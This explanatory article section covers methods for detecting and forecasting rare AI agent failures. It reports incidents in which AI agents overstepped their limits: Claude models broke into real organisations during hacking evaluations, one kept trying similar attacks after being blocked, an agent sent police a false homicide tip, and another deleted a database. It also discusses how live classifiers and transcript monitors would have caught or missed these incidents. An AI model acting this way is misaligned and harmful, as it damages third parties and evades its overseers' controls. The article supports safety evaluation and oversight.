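Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. It needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that fewer than one session in ten would contain a new kind of failure. With fewer, broader kinds, it would probably have needed fewer sessions. Another version used an automatic grader and carefully checked only some of its verdicts, which reduced the careful checks to 896 but increased the sessions to 8,943.

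The method can handle a mix of test tasks that differs from the mix in deployment, but only if the tester knows how much more or less common each task is in deployment. It also treats all failures alike. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can't put an upper bound on the expected harm from a failure too rare to detect if the damage it could do has no limit.

### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

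A safe reply in a test may have come close to being harmful. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99 times in 100, a test that asks once will probably record a refusal. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such near misses to predict failures that a test was too small to reveal.

They measure each request's elicitation probability p, which is the chance that the model's reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Sometimes they can calculate p directly from the model's probabilities for each word, and otherwise they sample many replies. They then convert p into a score:

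ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that among the highest scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the rarer requests that a larger deployment will contain. In an invented example, a test of 1,000 requests supplies the first two rows below, and the line supplies the others:

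| How rare the request is | Score ψ | Chance of a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

The test might well contain no harmful reply, but the forecast gives the riskiest of 100,000 requests about a one-in-five chance of getting one.

The researchers checked their forecasts on four Claude models, using requests for dangerous information. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The researchers' forecasts also worked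 fairly well for system prompts that might lead a model to choose power-seeking answers, though only on multiple-choice questions. None of the simulated deployments was more than 1,000 times as large as the test, and real ones can be far larger.

The method assumes that the test and deployment draw on the same mix of requests. It fails when deployment includes a condition missing from the test, because the line depends on only ten requests. If none of them involves a stray administrator password, the line can't be used to predict what the model would do with one.

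*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), a follow-up study, found that even a condition that is merely rare can cause this problem. They tested eleven models on real prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven, although the test and deployment prompts came from the same pool. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. They also prove that two mixes of situations can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough.

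The proposed remedy is to train the model so that its riskiest scores follow the line. In a game where a model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. When the test used only the mildest kind of attack, the original forecast's squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training corrected this too, but it used samples of the other kinds of attack. A company that has overlooked a condition won't have samples of it to train on.

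Other follow-up work makes rare failures easier to measure in situations the tester already has. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates unsafe versions of a model, which produce harmful replies more often, and reweights the results to estimate the original model's rate. With 500 samples, this method can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 for a given request. By the rule of three, ordinary sampling would need 30,000 clean replies just to show that the rate was no higher than that. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often twelve models consume extreme amounts of computing resources, again only for a chosen set of prompts.

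This work is easier for single replies than for agents. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or more replies per request when they couldn't calculate the probability directly. Repeating a two-day agent run 100 times would take 200 days of computing and measure the risk for only one task.

### Searching old transcripts

Since tests can't rule out rare failures, companies also look for failures that have already happened. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its hacking evaluations. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and by the next day had found six in which Claude broke into real organisations. The earliest dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic reached before its announcement had not noticed anything.

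The review missed the January incident involving Claude Opus 4.6 because the AI agent that did the searching overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across those transcripts in August while gathering records for METR, and found the incident about seven months after it happened.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage checked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

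That result is reassuring, but four known incidents are too few to test the search well. A method that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search. The first stage might have missed an agent that damaged a system without leaving a sign of internet access.

The outlet BTW Media explains why it would be misleading to conclude from six breakouts in 141,006 runs that Claude breaks out in about one run in 23,500. The runs involved different models and configurations, and some had much more opportunity than others to reach a real system. In four of the six, Claude attacked the same organisation, so they are hardly independent. The count was also incomplete, since a seventh run was discovered later.

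Anthropic took more than two months to notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the tip on July 18, and the company found it on September 28, after publishing the results of the wide search. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7.

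How quickly people notice a failure depends partly on who it harms. PocketOS discovered its loss almost at once because its customers couldn't find their bookings. The police had no reason to connect a tip in their spam folder with an AI company. Failures that affect strangers can therefore go unnoticed for months, even when the developer has a full transcript.

### Collections of incidents

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures from many companies. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles by event.

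Ezell and colleagues explain that the OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of human rights. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. Under these definitions, a malicious code change is probably a hazard if a reviewer rejects it, but an incident if it is accepted and damages someone's system. The agent may have behaved identically in both cases, so the number of incidents partly depends on how alert other people were.

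The monitor's entry on Anthropic's break-ins, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, shows how rough the data can be. An AI wrote the summary and the reason for classifying the event as an incident. The entry mentions three organisations and dates the events from April to July 2026, so it leaves out the January case. It also lists the AI system's task as "Event/anomaly detection", although the models were carrying out attacks. The break-ins count as one incident if counted by entries, but seven if counted by affected runs.

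News coverage favours events that are dramatic or involve well-known companies. A small firm whose agent deletes a folder may tell nobody.

The 698 cases and the OECD's entries, like single incident reports, can't give a failure rate, because outsiders don't know how many cases went unreported or how many runs agents completed. Even a trend is hard to interpret. If reported cases double while the use of agents triples, reported cases per run fall by a third, and the actual failure rate may fall further if journalists have also become more interested in the subject. The collections are more useful as a source of test scenarios, because a single well-documented case can show testers a condition they left out.

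### Limiting the damage after release

The number of failures before a company fixes a problem is roughly

failure rate × runs per day × days until the fix

At a rate of 0.03% and a million runs a day, a problem that takes 72 days to discover, as the police tip did, would cause 21,600 failures. A staged release reduces the number of runs, because the company gives the agent to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. With 1% of the users, the same problem would cause 216 failures in 72 days. If monitoring also cut the time to discovery to one day, the small group would see about three failures.

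This arithmetic is the main argument for staged release, but it assumes the first users resemble the later ones. Li and colleagues point out that beta testers may give a system different tasks from the general public. Some problems also appear only at scale, as when Waymo's cars overwhelmed the company's remote workers during the power cut. Access restrictions can also fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions that unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model.

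The evidence about monitoring is more direct, because Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents. One was Claude Code's live classifier, which reviews each action before it happens and can block it. Another reads transcripts afterwards.

| Model in the incident | Actions the live classifier would have blocked | Monitor that reads transcripts afterwards |
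|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Would probably have missed the incident |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Would have flagged it |
| Internal research model | 7% | Would have flagged it, probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

Blocking an action doesn't always end an attack. In a limited number of re-runs, Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. The classifier may have blocked so little of the research model's work because it is instructed to allow intended capture-the-flag exercises, and this run looked like one.

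Anthropic's filters against hacking were off during these tests. They would otherwise have stopped all three runs near the beginning, because the instructions for the exercise are enough to trigger them. The company reports that its newer monitors for sandbox escapes reliably detect the behaviour. But it built them after the first incidents, so their success on those transcripts is weaker evidence than success on a new kind of failure would be.

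The speed of detection matters as much as its accuracy. The Python registry's security system quickly removed Mythos 5's malicious package, but other systems had already installed it. PocketOS lost its database within seconds. A monitor that reads transcripts the next day can help a company repair such damage and prevent a repeat, but only a check before the action can prevent the first loss.

Incident reporting is meant to help other companies and the public. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California's SB 53 gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives them 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act also requires companies to report serious incidents. These laws concern critical or serious incidents, so they may not cover something like a false tip that nobody acted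 on.

The Next Web notes that companies have to report an incident only once they know about it. Anthropic's January case went undiscovered for about seven months, so a reporting deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days would have shortened the total delay very little. A strict deadline could discourage a company from searching its records, unless the law also requires it to monitor them. Companies' disclosures may also be incomplete. According to The Next Web, researchers said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed.

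It is too early to tell whether the laws reduce harm, but the events of July 2026 suggest that disclosure can help. Anthropic started its review because OpenAI had published an account of its own incident. Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on the first day of the review and told its evaluation partner about the open internet connection four days later. Without OpenAI's announcement, those evaluations might have continued with the connection open.
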